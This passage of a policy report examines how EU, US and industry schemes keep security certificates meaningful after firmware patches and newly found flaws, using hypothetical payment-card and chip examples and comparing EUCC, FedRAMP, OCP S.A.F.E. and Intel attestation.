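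| What the patch changes | What the vendor must do within five working days | Release before review | What happens to the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions outside the target of evaluation | Report the patch to the certification body | Yes | It stays the same |
| Something minor, of a kind determined in advance | Send the patch to the laboratory for review | Apparently yes | The certification body decides on a new version of the certificate and updates its report |
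| Code with a confirmed vulnerability that has critical effects on security | Send the patch to the laboratory for re-evaluation | Yes, in parallel with the re-evaluation | The certification body starts work once the laboratory informs it |
| Code with a newly found vulnerability that has no critical effects, where the fix is a major change | No special step: the ordinary review applies | No provision for it | The ordinary review decides |

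The second row includes "apparently" because the general wording allows the vendor to apply any patch made under the certified procedure, but only the third case expressly permits release in parallel. It is also unclear when the five days begin, though the release date is the natural reading.

The last row shows a weak point in the design. A flaw that is exploitable but not critical gets neither the light treatment of a minor change nor the early release allowed for a critical flaw. The regulation does not list "critical" among its defined terms, so a vendor has some reason to describe such a flaw as critical. Planned new features don't qualify for early release either, unless they lie outside the target or count as a predetermined minor change.

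Early release also does not clearly keep the product certified. Suppose the KV-7 has an approved procedure and the vendor ships firmware 3.4 on Monday. Nothing in Annex IV extends the existing certificate to 3.4 during the re-evaluation, and the vendor is still bound by its promise to sell only identical products under the certificate. The bank's patched cards are probably outside the certificate until the new one arrives. The bank is in a similar position to a US agency that follows NIST's advice to patch first, but somewhat better off, because a laboratory has already examined how the vendor makes and delivers patches and should receive this patch within a week or so.

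Buyers can check the certification report to see whether a product has such a procedure, because the report must record the procedure and the result of its assessment. Before the December 2025 amendment, this information had to appear in the executive summary. The European Commission has since moved it to the section on security policies, where fewer buyers are likely to see it.

### The Common Criteria extension for patches

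Annex IV leaves much of the detail open, including how a laboratory should assess a vendor's patch process. The Common Criteria did not cover this either. According to the ISO draft, they could support a first evaluation of a product but had no dedicated method for evaluating the changes in a patch.

In November 2023, ISO (2023) published a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 9569, to extend the standard. In the draft, the extension consists mainly of a new family of requirements for patch management, called ALC_PAM, with 25 steps for evaluators. The annexes include a template for reporting whether a patch is relevant to security, and example policies for monitoring and assessing flaws, releasing patches and updating the user guidance. The draft also includes sample technical requirements for downloading and activating a patch.

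ISO's abstract limits the specification's requirements to the initial product and the manufacturer's life-cycle processes, and excludes evaluation or testing of the final, patched product. The draft discusses ways to evaluate a patched product but doesn't choose a standard method. An evaluator who follows the specification can therefore tell a buyer that the vendor's process for making patches is sound, but can't confirm that any particular patch is.

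Combitech strongly recommends that vendors meet the specification, and its certification body will use the specification's steps for evaluators. This makes the extension part of at least one EUCC body's working procedures. But adopting the extension doesn't test it, and Combitech's document contains no results from a real product. A useful trial would involve certifying a product with ALC_PAM, releasing several patches, and having a laboratory test each one fully to see whether the process had missed any problems.

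### How much use the rules have had

EUCC is a young scheme, and there is little public experience of its rules on changes. One certificate in ENISA's online library, published on 10 December 2025, is numbered EUCC-3090-2025-10_0005. The last four digits suggest that its certification body had issued about five certificates that year. The library lists the certificate, its report and its security target as three separate documents, and at some later date it held 175 documents. If the library was complete and every certificate had three entries, there were at most 58 certificates, and probably fewer, because the 175 documents included guidelines and opinions.

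The library's list does not show whether any certificate includes a patch management procedure. There are so few certificates that somebody could check the security-policy section of each certification report without much work. Counting the published maintenance reports would be just as useful, since it would show how often certification bodies accept a change as minor.

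## What EU rules require when a flaw is found in a certified product

A separate chapter of the EUCC regulation (Articles 32 to 39) covers what must happen when someone finds a flaw in a certified product that hasn't changed. Unlike with new firmware, the vendor doesn't choose when the process starts. The December 2025 amendment didn't change this chapter.

A hypothetical security chip, the QX-4, has an EUCC certificate at AVA_VAN.5, valid from June 2026 to June 2031. The maker of the KV-7 payment card builds the chip into its card. In March 2027 a university researcher emails the chip maker to say that she can recover a signing key by measuring the chip's electromagnetic emissions.

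### Who has to watch for flaws

Under Article 27 of the European Commission's regulation, the vendor must monitor information from any source about flaws in its product and in the parts it depends on. It must also publish a way for outsiders to report flaws (Article 33). The certification body monitors the products it has certified (Article 26), using complaints, flaw reports and information from market surveillance authorities, which enforce EU product rules. The national authority monitors the vendor, the certification body and the certified products (Article 25), and checks whether the assurance stated in certificates still holds as threats change. It also samples certified products each year and can ask the certification body to review a sampled product again, even if nobody has reported a flaw.

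In practice the vendor does most of the monitoring, because the authorities mainly react to what others tell them. In its comments on the draft regulation, the industry association Eurosmart (2023) asked who would pay for the extra reviews. The final articles on monitoring don't settle this.

The regulation gives little detail on method, leaving that to ENISA's *EUCC Guidelines on Vulnerability Management and Disclosure and ECCG opinion* (2025). The guidelines are for vendors, laboratories, certification bodies, national authorities and the national incident-response teams that coordinate disclosure. According to YesWeHack's *EUCC cyber certification scheme enters early adopter phase* (2025), the guidelines suggest that vendors publish a contact address for flaw reports, and they list bug bounties and dark-web monitoring among the ways to learn of flaws. YesWeHack sells bug bounty programmes,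 which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, so it has a commercial interest in emphasising them.

### How the vendor judges the flaw

The chip maker must record the researcher's report and carry out a vulnerability impact analysis. Article 34 requires a timeframe "appropriate for the exploitability and criticality" of the flaw but sets no number of days. The draft that Eurosmart saw required the chip maker to notify the certification body within three days of learning of a possible flaw. Under the final text, the chip maker does the analysis first and reports only if the result warrants it.

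The analysis compares the flaw with what the certificate claims. The vendor scores the attack potential with the same method evaluators use. If the attack requires a higher potential than the certified level covers, the Common Criteria term for the flaw is "residual", meaning it is real but outside the certificate's claims.

Suppose the researcher's attack needs an expert, costly equipment and several days alone with the chip, and this adds up to a high attack potential. The QX-4 must withstand attackers of high potential, so the flaw counts as exploitable and puts the certificate at risk. If the same chip had been certified at AVA_VAN.3, the flaw would be residual and the certificate would remain valid. The vendor would only have to keep monitoring the flaw in case a change in the chip's environment made it exploitable.

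This is logical, since a stronger claim is easier to refute, but it can mislead buyers. If two chips have the same flaw, the one certified at the higher level may lose its certificate while the other keeps a clean record.

The score can also change while the chip stays the same. If the researcher publishes her software, the next attacker needs less time and skill, so a flaw that was residual in March may be exploitable by June. A vendor therefore can't treat the first calculation as final.

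A bigger difficulty is that the vendor scores the attack and benefits if it looks hard. Even Eurosmart, an industry group, asked how anyone would ensure that vendors had the expertise to score attacks correctly. If the vendor decides that the flaw doesn't affect conformity, it apparently has no duty to report it. The certification body can ask for the information under Article 33, but it has to know that there is something to ask about.

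### Repair or withdrawal

When a flaw is likely to affect a certified product's conformity, the vendor must write a report. Article 35 requires the report to cover the flaw's effect on the product, how close or available an attack is, and whether and how the vendor can remedy the flaw. The vendor must send the report "without undue delay" to the certification body or the national authority.

If there is a remedy, the vendor proposes it and the certification body reviews the certificate (Article 36). A firmware fix will usually require re-evaluation, because repairing an exploitable flaw counts as a major change. If the flaw is exploitable and there is no remedy, Article 35 requires the certification body to withdraw the certificate and provides no grace period.

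Much therefore depends on the word "remedied", which the regulation doesn't define. Suppose the leak is in the QX-4's signing circuit. The chip maker could release firmware that works around the circuit, which looks like a remedy. It could also offer to drop signing from the target of evaluation or accept a lower AVA_VAN level, but either change would reduce what is certified without fixing the leak. Article 13 lets a certification body replace a certificate with one of different scope, and according to the European Commission's recitals, this keeps users informed of the current scope and assurance level. It is unclear whether reducing what is certified counts as a remedy under Article 35, but a vendor facing compulsory withdrawal has a strong incentive to argue that it does.

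### Who learns of the flaw, and when

When a potential flaw in a certified part affects a composite product built on it, the part's vendor must inform the holder of the dependent certificate. Because the duty covers "potential" flaws, the chip maker can't wait for its analysis to finish. The KV-7's vendor must then do its own analysis. No article automatically withdraws the card's certificate when the chip loses its certificate, so the outcome depends on how the card uses the chip. ENISA intends to extend its guidelines to composite products, which would help in such cases.

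The certification body informs the national authority of the flaw's impact, the planned changes and any implications for other certified products, but leaves out the details of how to exploit it (Article 37). The national authority shares what is relevant with ENISA and the national authorities of other countries, which may ask certification bodies to check other products for the same flaw. Eurosmart wanted to limit this sharing to the countries affected, on a need-to-know basis, but the final text did not adopt that limit.

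Article 39 requires vendors to disclose only some flaws to the public. Once a certificate is withdrawn, the vendor must register any "publicly known and remediated" flaw in the European vulnerability database or a similar public list. Withdrawal includes the routine replacement of an old certificate after a successful repair, so the rule also applies to patched chips. It doesn't cover flaws that have no remedy, which owners arguably most need to know about, or flaws that the vendor found and repaired without anybody else noticing. If a chip's flaw can't be fixed, its owners would see that the certificate had been withdrawn, because ENISA publishes its status, but Article 39 wouldn't oblige the vendor to tell them why.

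The draft also let vendors impose an embargo of up to 30 days while they analysed a flaw. The final text has no embargo, so the vendor and the researcher have to agree on a publication date. According to YesWeHack, ENISA's guidelines tell vendors to follow the international standard on vulnerability disclosure, ISO/IEC 29147.

Few of these steps have a fixed deadline:

| Step | Article | Time limit |
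|---|---|---|
| Vendor analyses a potential flaw | 34 | "Appropriate" to the flaw |
| Vendor reports a flaw that affects conformity | 35 | Without undue delay |
| Vendor proposes a remedy for a flaw | 36 | None |
| Vendor proposes a remedy for a non-conforming product | 28 | Set by the certification body, at most 30 days |
| Vendor remedies a breach of its own duties | 29 | Set by the certification body, at most 30 days |
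| Certification body suspends a certificate | 30 | At most 42 days, or 1 year in total with extensions |
| Vendor sends a patch to the laboratory under an approved patch procedure | Annex IV | 5 working days |
| Vendor keeps its records and a specimen of the product | 41 | At least 5 years after withdrawal |

Eurosmart complained that the draft set deadlines for vendors but none for authorities or laboratories. The final text has fewer deadlines for vendors, rather than new ones for authorities.

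### Non-conformity and non-compliance

The two 30-day limits in the table apply to different problems. Article 28 covers products that don't meet the scheme's requirements, but expressly excludes vulnerabilities. For example, the certification body might find that the QX-4 chips on sale contain a different firmware build from the certified one. The certification body then tells the vendor and sets a period for proposing a remedy. It may suspend the certificate at once in an emergency or if the vendor doesn't cooperate, and it must suspend or withdraw the certificate if no adequate proposal arrives in time.

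Article 29 covers vendors that breach their obligations, for instance by giving the laboratory incomplete information, failing to monitor flaws, or ignoring the rules on handling them. It sets out a similar sequence of steps, and if the breach continues or recurs, the certification body must withdraw the certificate.

A flaw can therefore lead indirectly to a 30-day deadline. If the chip maker leaves the researcher's email unanswered for months, the certification body can act on that conduct under Article 29. It first has to find out, perhaps from the researcher.

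### Suspension

When a flaw is found, Article 13 lets the certification body suspend the certificate while the vendor carries out a remedy. The draft would have required suspension for as long as the certification body was assessing the vendor's fix. Eurosmart called this a critical issue and proposed adding "if necessary", and the final version leaves the decision to the certification body.

The first suspension lasts at most 42 days, counted from the day after the decision. The national authority may extend it in justified cases, up to a total of one year. The certification body tells the vendor and the national authority why it suspended the certificate, for how long, and what the vendor must do. The vendor must then notify buyers of the affected products and publish the reasons, except any part that would create a security risk or reveal sensitive information.

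A suspended certificate is still valid under the explicit terms of Article 30, but the vendor must immediately stop advertising the product as certified. This could cause trouble in contracts, because ENISA has to list each certificate as in force, suspended, withdrawn or expired. A bank that requires a "valid" certificate might accept the QX-4 during a suspension, while one that requires a certificate "in force" might not.

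A suspension normally ends when the certification body finishes its review and confirms, replaces or withdraws the certificate. The regulation doesn't specify what happens if the 42 days run out with the review unfinished and no extension. On a literal reading, the suspension lapses and the vendor may advertise again, with the flaw still there. A careful certification body would presumably ask for an extension or withdraw the certificate before then.

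### One chip, two kinds of flaw

The table traces the steps from the researcher's report to the outcome, first if the leak is in replaceable firmware, then if it is in the signing circuit with no workaround on the chip. The QX-4 has an approved patch procedure, and the chip maker classes the firmware flaw as critical.

| Date | Leak in firmware | Leak in silicon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The chip maker records the report, starts its analysis and warns the KV-7's vendor | The same |
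| 22 March | It reports an exploitable flaw and proposes a patch | It reports an exploitable flaw without a remedy |
| 6 April | The certification body suspends the certificate for 42 days | The certification body withdraws the certificate |
| 12 April | The chip maker releases the patch | The KV-7's vendor studies whether the card can avoid the circuit |
| 19 April | Last day to send the patch to the laboratory | |
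| 18 May | The 42 days end; the national authority has extended the suspension to 31 July | The KV-7's vendor submits card firmware that signs without the circuit |
| 30 July | The certification body replaces the certificate with one for the patched chip, and the chip maker registers the flaw | The card's laboratory is still working on the re-evaluation |
| 6 April 2028 | Last possible day of the suspension, had the authority kept extending it | |

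Only 19 April, 18 May and 6 April 2028 follow from fixed limits. The other dates are guesses, and the vendor could have taken much longer over its analysis without clearly breaking a rule. Real cases are also likely to involve an extension like the one in May, since a laboratory may well need more than 42 days to re-evaluate a chip at AVA_VAN.5.

The process moves faster when a flaw is in the silicon, because the certification body has no fix to wait for. Such a flaw is nonetheless worse for everyone who owns the chip. Their protection depends on the companies that built products around it, which may need months to find a way around the flawed circuit.

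### Products already in use

Suspending a certificate doesn't disable, recall or restrict devices already in customers' servers. The European Commission's recitals mention limits on the "promotion and use" of a suspended product, but the articles impose duties only on the vendor and the authorities. The bank can keep signing payments with its KV-7 cards, and no article requires it to install a patch. Withdrawing a certificate imposes no duties on owners either.

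The practical effect of a suspension comes from requirements outside the scheme. If a supervisor, an insurer or a contract requires certified equipment, the bank will have to explain why its equipment is not certified. If another EU law treats an EUCC certificate as evidence of compliance, the national authority must tell the market surveillance authority about the suspension, which could matter far more to a vendor than losing the right to use a label.

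The bank does at least get a message from the vendor, with reasons, which is better than having to watch a public list. But the vendor can only send that message if it knows who its buyers are. Eurosmart asked whether vendors would have to keep records of their buyers, and the answer isn't obvious for a chip that passes through card makers and resellers before it reaches a bank.

### Reassessment without a known flaw

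The QX-4's maker can ask for a reassessment against newer attacks even if nobody has reported a flaw, and under Article 13 a certification body may start a review "for other justified reasons". The laboratory that did the earlier evaluation normally does the reassessment and reuses every result that still applies. It concentrates on searching for vulnerabilities and collects new evidence that the maker has kept its development environment secure.

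Before December 2025, the regulation said only that the certificate's status would change according to the general rules on review. Under the European Commission's amendment, if the chip passes, the certification body confirms the certificate or replaces it with one that has the same scope and a later expiry date. If the chip fails, the body must withdraw the certificate but may issue a new one with a different scope.

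The draft explicitly allowed a chip that no longer met AVA_VAN.5 to keep its certificate at whatever lower level it still reached. Eurosmart pointed out that many certificates also claim conformity with a protection profile (a standard set of requirements for a type of product), which a chip that drops a level may no longer meet. The new certificate would then have to drop that claim too. Under the final rules a lower level presumably counts as a "different scope", but the new certificate would be of little use to a buyer who needs the profile.

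When reassessment depends on the vendor's request, a vendor that suspects its chip would fail has no reason to ask until the certificate is close to expiry. The products that most need reassessment are therefore the most likely to get it late. The national authority's yearly sample includes some of these products, and the certificates of the rest expire at the end of their five-year term.

### The Cyber Resilience Act's separate duty to report

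EUCC certification is voluntary, but the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of hardware and software products, applies to manufacturers whether or not they certify. According to the European standards organisations CEN-CENELEC (2025), the Act requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect a product's security. Manufacturers report both through a single platform.

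Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this duty applies from 11 September 2026, while YesWeHack gives 11 December 2027 as the general start date. A manufacturer has 24 hours from learning of the exploitation to send a first warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. These deadlines are much more exact than EUCC's "without undue delay".

The EUCC duty depends on whether an attacker of the certified strength could use the flaw, while the Act's duty depends on whether somebody is using it. The researcher's attack on the QX-4 must be reported to the certification body even if no criminal has ever tried it, but it doesn't trigger the Act's duty. If a spy agency uses a difficult attack on a product certified at AVA_VAN.2, the flaw may be residual under EUCC, so the certificate stays valid, but the manufacturer still has to report it under the Act within a day. The Act's duty also covers the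 whole product, while an EUCC certificate may cover only part of one.

A vendor whose certified chip has an exploited flaw may therefore have to report it twice, to different recipients and with different content. ENISA plans to revise its EUCC guidelines for consistency with the Act, and the revision could usefully specify when a single report is enough. EUCC and the Act may become more closely linked if the Commission uses its power to name certification schemes that manufacturers can rely on to show compliance with the Act. If the Commission named EUCC, suspending a certificate could call into question whether the product may legally be on the EU market, and certification bodies might become more reluctant to suspend certificates.

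### Would the threat of suspension keep flaws secret?

There is no well-known case of a suspended EUCC certificate. ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Certificates*, the official public list, had 112 entries in one 2026 copy, and checking the status of each would settle whether any has been suspended. TrustCB's *EUCC Certificates* (2025), the list of one certification body, also has a column for compliance status. Even if every certificate were in force, that would be little evidence of how the rules work when a flaw is found, because the scheme only began issuing certificates in 2025 and most flaws take time to surface.

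So there is no record to test the objection that vendors who fear suspension will hide their flaws. The reasoning is that the vendor often knows about a flaw first and decides whether it affects conformity. If the vendor honestly says that it does, it can lose the right to advertise and have to write to its customers. EUCC also offers no explicit reward for reporting flaws voluntarily, whereas the CMVP considers whether a vendor reported a problem unprompted.

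Several features of the final rules reduce the risk that they will discourage vendors from disclosing flaws. Suspension is optional and usually short. A vendor can keep exploitation details out of its notice to buyers, and hiding a flaw is itself a breach that can lead to withdrawal. Outsiders may also find a flaw that a vendor has hidden, which would leave the vendor in a much worse position once it became public. Academic and commercial researchers, not the vendors, discovered ROCA and EUCLEAK, two of the best-known flaws in certified chips. Eurosmart, whose members had the most to lose, objected strongly to compulsory suspension but didn't argue that it would discourage disclosure.

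The objection is stronger against compulsory withdrawal. A chip maker that finds an unfixable hardware flaw in its own chip knows that an honest report will permanently end the certificate and force every card maker using the chip to respond. It also controls the calculation that decides whether the flaw is residual, so it is tempted less to hide the flaw than to score the attack as slightly harder than it is. Having the laboratory check the score whenever a vendor classes a hardware flaw as residual would remove much of this temptation, though it would take some laboratory time.

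## The view that assurance should attach to the update process or to each release

Under both US and EU rules, a certificate starts from one tested version, and later versions gain certification through reviews. Some people argue that this can't work when a vendor patches its product every few weeks, because the certified version is almost always out of date.

Suppose the vendor of the KV-7, the hypothetical payment card, releases firmware every six weeks, and each revalidation takes 18 weeks. The vendor submits release A on the day it comes out. By the time A is certified, there are three newer releases. The vendor submits the latest, and certifying it takes another 18 weeks. A bank that insists on certified firmware therefore runs release A until it is 36 weeks old. If the release after A fixed a serious flaw, the bank's cards keep that flaw for 30 weeks after the fix came out. The CMVP's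 CVE route might shorten this delay for a published flaw, but not for one the vendor fixed without disclosing.

FedRAMP, the US programme for cloud services, makes this case most directly. In its policy on cryptographic modules, FedRAMP (2025) writes that "known vulnerabilities can create risks that outweigh the assurance value provided through validation". It adds that staying on a validated module can also delay updates to other software, because the operating system and other libraries have to remain compatible with the old module. The bank may then run outdated code unrelated to cryptography.

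One argument for certifying the vendor's process is that its practices may change less than its firmware. A vendor that ships a release every six weeks ships about 43 during a five-year certificate. Testing one release gives evidence mostly about that release, while a yearly audit of how the vendor reviews code, runs regression tests, guards its signing key and responds to flaw reports gives some evidence about all 43, including those not yet written. EUCC's patch management procedure applies part of this idea.

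### Accepting later versions of a validated module

FedRAMP approved its policy in January 2025, after consulting NIST and the White House budget office. The policy distinguishes an "update stream" of the vendor's latest patches, whether or not the CMVP has validated them, from a "validated module stream" of only the latest validated ones. FedRAMP encourages update streams, but each cloud provider evaluates the risks, picks one type as its default and records the choice in its security plan.

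FedRAMP generally prefers a patched module without validation to a validated module with a known flaw. NIST also advises agencies to patch first, but FedRAMP requires it. A provider must promptly install any feasible update that would remove the flaw, "whether or not its cryptographic modules are FIPS validated".

The order can reverse if other measures already contain the flaw. For example, an attacker might be able to exploit a flaw in the KV-7 only through a management port that the provider has disconnected. The provider then weighs the remaining risk against the chance that the patch has weaknesses of its own. FedRAMP suggests looking at how mature the software is, how much of the validated source code it retains, and how well the vendor has done in past validations.

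Providers that use update streams have to meet several conditions:

- They must document every module and version they use and give FedRAMP and the agencies complete visibility of the versions in use, without exceptions.
- They must keep evidence that updated major versions went to the CMVP within six months of release.
- They may not describe a module with vague terms such as "FIPS compliant".

A module with no validated ancestor gets stricter treatment. The provider needs a plan to replace it or move to a validated line, and an independent assessor must examine the module comprehensively.

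The six-month condition is weaker than it looks. It sets a deadline for submission, not approval. FedRAMP also doesn't define a "major" version, so a vendor might never submit many of its releases. The condition binds the cloud provider, which often buys the module from a supplier. FedRAMP only recommends that providers ask their suppliers to resubmit changed modules, so a provider can miss the deadline because of its supplier's decision.

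FedRAMP has since loosened the basic requirement. *Using Cryptographic Modules* (2025), written for its new "20x" authorisation process, no longer required providers of moderate-impact services to use validated modules or their update streams. *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026), launched in June 2026, divides services into four classes. Providers *may* use validated modules or their update streams in Classes A and B, *should* in Class C and *must* in Class D. An update stream counts as much as a validated module in every class, and there is no six-month deadline.

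They do require the original module's validation to be active. Read literally, this means an update stream stops counting when its parent module becomes historical, which was due to happen to all remaining FIPS 140-2 modules in September 2026. In July, FedRAMP (2026) gave three options to providers whose FIPS 140-3 replacement was still awaiting approval: move to an already approved module, stay on the historical one, or move early to the unapproved one. Providers have to track either of the last two as an open vulnerability. FedRAMP said it "cannot and will not help you make a decision here", so the preference for newer code doesn't extend to a new module line awaiting its first validation.

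One objection is that a good process can produce a bad patch. In 2022 Intel postponed its enforcement dates for a security update that had caused functional problems on some products. FedRAMP strongly prefers modules whose algorithms have passed NIST's automated tests, which a vendor can run on every release. Those tests would not have caught the timing leak in the KV-7's firmware 3.3, because every signature was correct.

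Supporters of a rule that favours prompt updates can reply that an attacker can look up a published flaw in the old version but has to find a new one in the patch. That reply works for honest mistakes, but less well if an attacker gets into the vendor's build system, because the rule would then deliver the malicious patch quickly to everyone. Outside review of each release is meant to deal with both accidental flaws and malicious patches.

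### Reviewing every release

The Open Compute Project is a non-profit through which large data-centre operators and their suppliers share hardware designs. In October 2023 it launched a review programme called S.A.F.E. Previously, several cloud companies might each commission an audit of the same device. The project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023) calls for one shared review to replace these audits and requires every production version of a device's firmware to go through it.

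The vendor picks a reviewer from an approved list, and the two agree on the scope. The reviewer starts with the threat model, a description of who might attack the device, how, and what they would want from it. If the vendor has none, the reviewer writes one. The reviewer then reads the source code, the vendor fixes any problems found, and the reviewer checks the fixes before issuing the final reports.

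There are three scopes, each building on the one before:

- Scope 1 covers the architecture and source code, including the permanent start-up code. The reviewer looks for such things as memory errors, hard-coded passwords, leftover debugging access and ways around the signature check on updates.
- Scope 2 adds the boundaries between parts of the device, including attestation across them.
- Scope 3 adds physical attacks, such as disturbing the chip's power supply to make it skip an instruction, or measuring its emissions.

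A Scope 1 review of the KV-7 might not cover the faster signing routine, because resistance to side-channel attacks, including timing attacks, is listed under Scope 3.

An OCP S.A.F.E. review has no pass mark. *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025), a guide from the reviewing company NCC Group, explains that the result only assures readers that somebody carried out a standardised review. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, the project partly filled this gap in January 2026 with S.O.L.I.D., a set of security requirements for particular kinds of device.

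The vendor gets a detailed, confidential report, and the public gets a "short-form report", a small file signed by the reviewer. It names the vendor, device and firmware version, gives the firmware's hash, and lists each vulnerability with a severity score and a brief summary. To claim S.A.F.E. endorsement, a vendor must publish this file for that exact combination of product and firmware.

*Securing Hardware and Firmware Supply Chains* explains how a buyer uses a short-form report. Suppose the KV-7 has one for firmware 3.4. The bank asks a card for an attestation report and compares its measurements with the vendor's signed reference file to confirm that the firmware came from the vendor. It then checks the reviewer's signature on the short-form report and compares the measurements with those listed there. If they match, the card is running the code that the reviewer read. The bank still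 has to read the list of open issues and decide whether to accept them.

The reviewer's signature also helps protect against theft of the vendor's signing key. A thief could sign malicious firmware as the vendor, but no short-form report would match its hash. The bank benefits only if it checks the firmware's hash against the report, since the card itself would accept the vendor's signature.

#### How many reviews, and how long they take

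Neither the framework nor the reviewers' guides give a total number of reports, but the reports can be counted in a public repository arranged by vendor, year and product. Products known to have been reviewed include Caliptra, an open-source security component for data-centre chips founded by AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and two products from the firmware company AMI that completed both reviews in 2024.

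NCC Group (2023) reviewed Caliptra for Microsoft during August and September 2023, so the review took two months at most. It found 26 vulnerabilities, which NCC Group says the Caliptra team addressed before publication. This is good evidence that reading source code finds real problems, though it doesn't show how many the reviewers missed.

For later releases, the reviewer looks only at what changed and its side effects. This matters for a product with a release every six weeks, because a two-month review would be too slow. IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Assessments*, from one of the three founding reviewers, anticipates 75–90% less code review effort than for the first assessment. If the first took 40 working days, a follow-up would take 4 to 10. This forecast comes from a company that sells the reviews, and it leaves out retesting and the wait for a reviewer to become free. According to IOActive,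 the project also requires AI-assisted review alongside the human experts from January 2027, which might shorten the work further.

Microsoft, the programme's most important user, requires much less than a review of every release. It signs start-up firmware from other companies so that PCs and servers will load it. Pratishtha (2025), in *Signing with the new 2023 Microsoft UEFI certificates*, announced that companies submitting this firmware would need an annual independent audit from October 2025. Microsoft also requires an immediate audit after a vulnerability or a major code change. A vendor that releases every six weeks could therefore ship eight or nine releases under one audit, if none counts as major. This brings back the problem of who decides which changes are small.

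#### Reviewers whom vendors pay

Under S.A.F.E., the vendor chooses and pays the reviewer, as it does a testing laboratory under the CMVP or EUCC. In those two schemes, an authority also checks each report. S.A.F.E. has a committee that approves reviewers, but the framework doesn't describe anyone checking each report.

The vendor also controls publication. Kondziela and colleagues note that no part of a review becomes public unless the vendor requests it. The vendor can withhold serious findings, typically for up to 90 days, or withhold the whole report until it has fixed them. IOActive tells customers that they can choose never to publish. A buyer who finds no report for a release therefore can't tell whether nobody reviewed it or the review went badly.

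The programme partly addresses this. New reviewers get a one-year probation, and later approvals last one to three years. The committee can suspend a reviewer at any time, for instance for endorsing firmware with hard-coded passwords. A vendor can't use a reviewer that it controls or one affiliated with a firm that sells exploits. Reviewers may refuse to write a short-form report if the vendor withheld too much information.

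Buyers are probably the strongest protection. A large cloud company can refuse to install firmware without a matching report, and can ask to see unpublished findings under a confidentiality agreement. A bank that buys a few hundred payment cards has much less leverage. Requiring reviewers to publish the hash of every release they begin to review, even if the findings stay secret, would help small buyers and cost very little.

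### Reporting the running version

A short-form report is useful only if the buyer knows which firmware a device is running. Intel has built a system that reports this continuously and marks a device as out of date after someone finds a flaw.

It applies to SGX and TDX, Intel processor features that protect a program or virtual machine from whoever operates the server. A customer renting the server can ask it for a signed attestation report. The "trusted computing base" is everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold, including the processor's microcode (its lowest-level firmware). Each part has a security version number. According to *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, a post by Scott_R_Intel on Intel's forum, Intel may raise the number when it fixes a security problem, and doing so also gives the processor rollback protection.

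Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* describes what happens after a flaw, which Intel calls a recovery of the trusted computing base:

1. Intel discloses the flaw and releases the repaired component.
2. It publishes new signed reference data with the version numbers that a repaired server should report, and new certificates for the keys that servers use in attestation.
3. The operator installs the repair. Some repairs work while the server is running, and others need new start-up firmware and a restart.
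4. The customer's software compares the server's report with the reference data and gets a status, such as "UpToDate" or "OutOfDate".

No laboratory takes part, so there is no queue. But Intel keeps old and new reference data valid side by side for a year. A customer who sets the request to "early" gets the new data at once, while the default, "standard", gives data 12 months behind.

| Recovery event | New data with "early" | New data by default |
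|---|---|---|
| 19 | 13 May 2025 | 13 May 2026 |
| 20 | 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2026 |
| 21 (TDX only) | 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2027 |

A server could therefore have lacked the repairs from all three events on 1 March 2026 and still counted as up to date by default.

Some delay is reasonable, because otherwise every unpatched server would become "OutOfDate" on the day of disclosure, and services that refuse such servers would stop before their operators had time to install a patch. But the delay used to be much shorter. Beekman (2025), in *Act now*, writes that valid sets of reference data were once at most six weeks apart. The gap grew to as much as six months for an event in March 2024 and 12 months for one that November. He objected that a cloud operator could leave a flaw unpatched for a year without the customer being able to tell. Beekman works for Fortanix, which sells attestation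 services, but Intel's own dates support his account.

Since April 2025, Intel has published a signed list of event numbers so that customers' software can recognise old data. This fixes the problem only for customers who check the number or ask for early data. Those who rely on the default may not know they have accepted a year's delay.

#### How a customer sets a deadline

Intel advises customers to check the status, confirm that its date falls within an acceptable grace period, and read the list of security advisories. Suppose a bank that rents servers allows 60 days for repairs. After event 20, on 12 August 2025, it requests the early data and accepts servers without the new repair until 11 October, when its software stops sending them keys. The bank might allow only a week for a flaw that criminals are already exploiting, or longer if an attacker would need physical access to the server.

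This deadline has more practical effect than an entry on a public list. A device keeps working after its CMVP certificate becomes historical, but a bank that enforces attestation automatically stops using an unpatched server. Once Intel stops servicing an old processor, it also stops assessing it for flaws, and from the next recovery event onward it gives that processor no positive attestation result.

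Automatic enforcement also spreads mistakes quickly. Scott_R_Intel admitted in *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update* that, after event 19, Intel's service wrongly required new start-up firmware from some servers that should have needed only a simpler microcode update. After events 18 and 20, Intel's checking software could leave some advisories off its list, though the status was correct. Intel fixed this in late 2025.

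#### What attestation can't show

Attestation shows which version a server is running, but not whether that version is secure. "UpToDate" means that the server has the fixes Intel requires for the flaws it has disclosed. Intel also decides when to disclose a flaw and which servers it affects, so it is judging its own product. If Intel misses a flaw, affected servers keep their "UpToDate" status.

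Supporters can reply that attestation was never supposed to replace review. The bank could accept a KV-7 only if its attested firmware hash appears in a reviewer's signed report and the firmware is recent enough to meet the bank's deadline. Combining attestation and review seems better than using either alone, but it requires the vendor to have every release reviewed within the deadline.

The arrangement also fails if somebody steals the device's signing key. The TEE.Fail attack showed that this is practical for an attacker with physical access to the server. An owner can restrict who gets near the machines, and Intel can stop trusting a key once somebody discovers the theft. Neither measure helps much if a previous owner of a second-hand processor secretly copied its key.

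## How long US revalidation takes: the backlog from 2020 to 2026

The case for certifying a vendor's process, or each of its releases, depends on how slow revalidation currently is. The KV-7 example assumed a new release every six weeks and 18 weeks for each revalidation. If the CMVP could finish in three weeks, a bank could insist on certified firmware and lose little.

Waits for US revalidation were very long for several years. Tying a certificate to one version may create more reviews than any authority can do promptly, in which case the rule has to change. Or the CMVP may have had too few reviewers, in which case NIST could keep its strict rule and hire more people. Choosing between these explanations requires separating the time people spend working on a submission from the time it spends waiting.

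### The stages and who acts in each

While a laboratory is testing a module, the vendor can put it on a public list of modules under test. When the laboratory submits its report, the module moves to the list of modules in process. NIST's *Modules In Process* defines the stages on that second list:

| Stage | What happens | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Cost Recovery | NIST collects its fee, where one applies | NIST's billing office and the laboratory |
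| Pending Resubmission | The laboratory answers comments from a quick first check, called triage | Laboratory |
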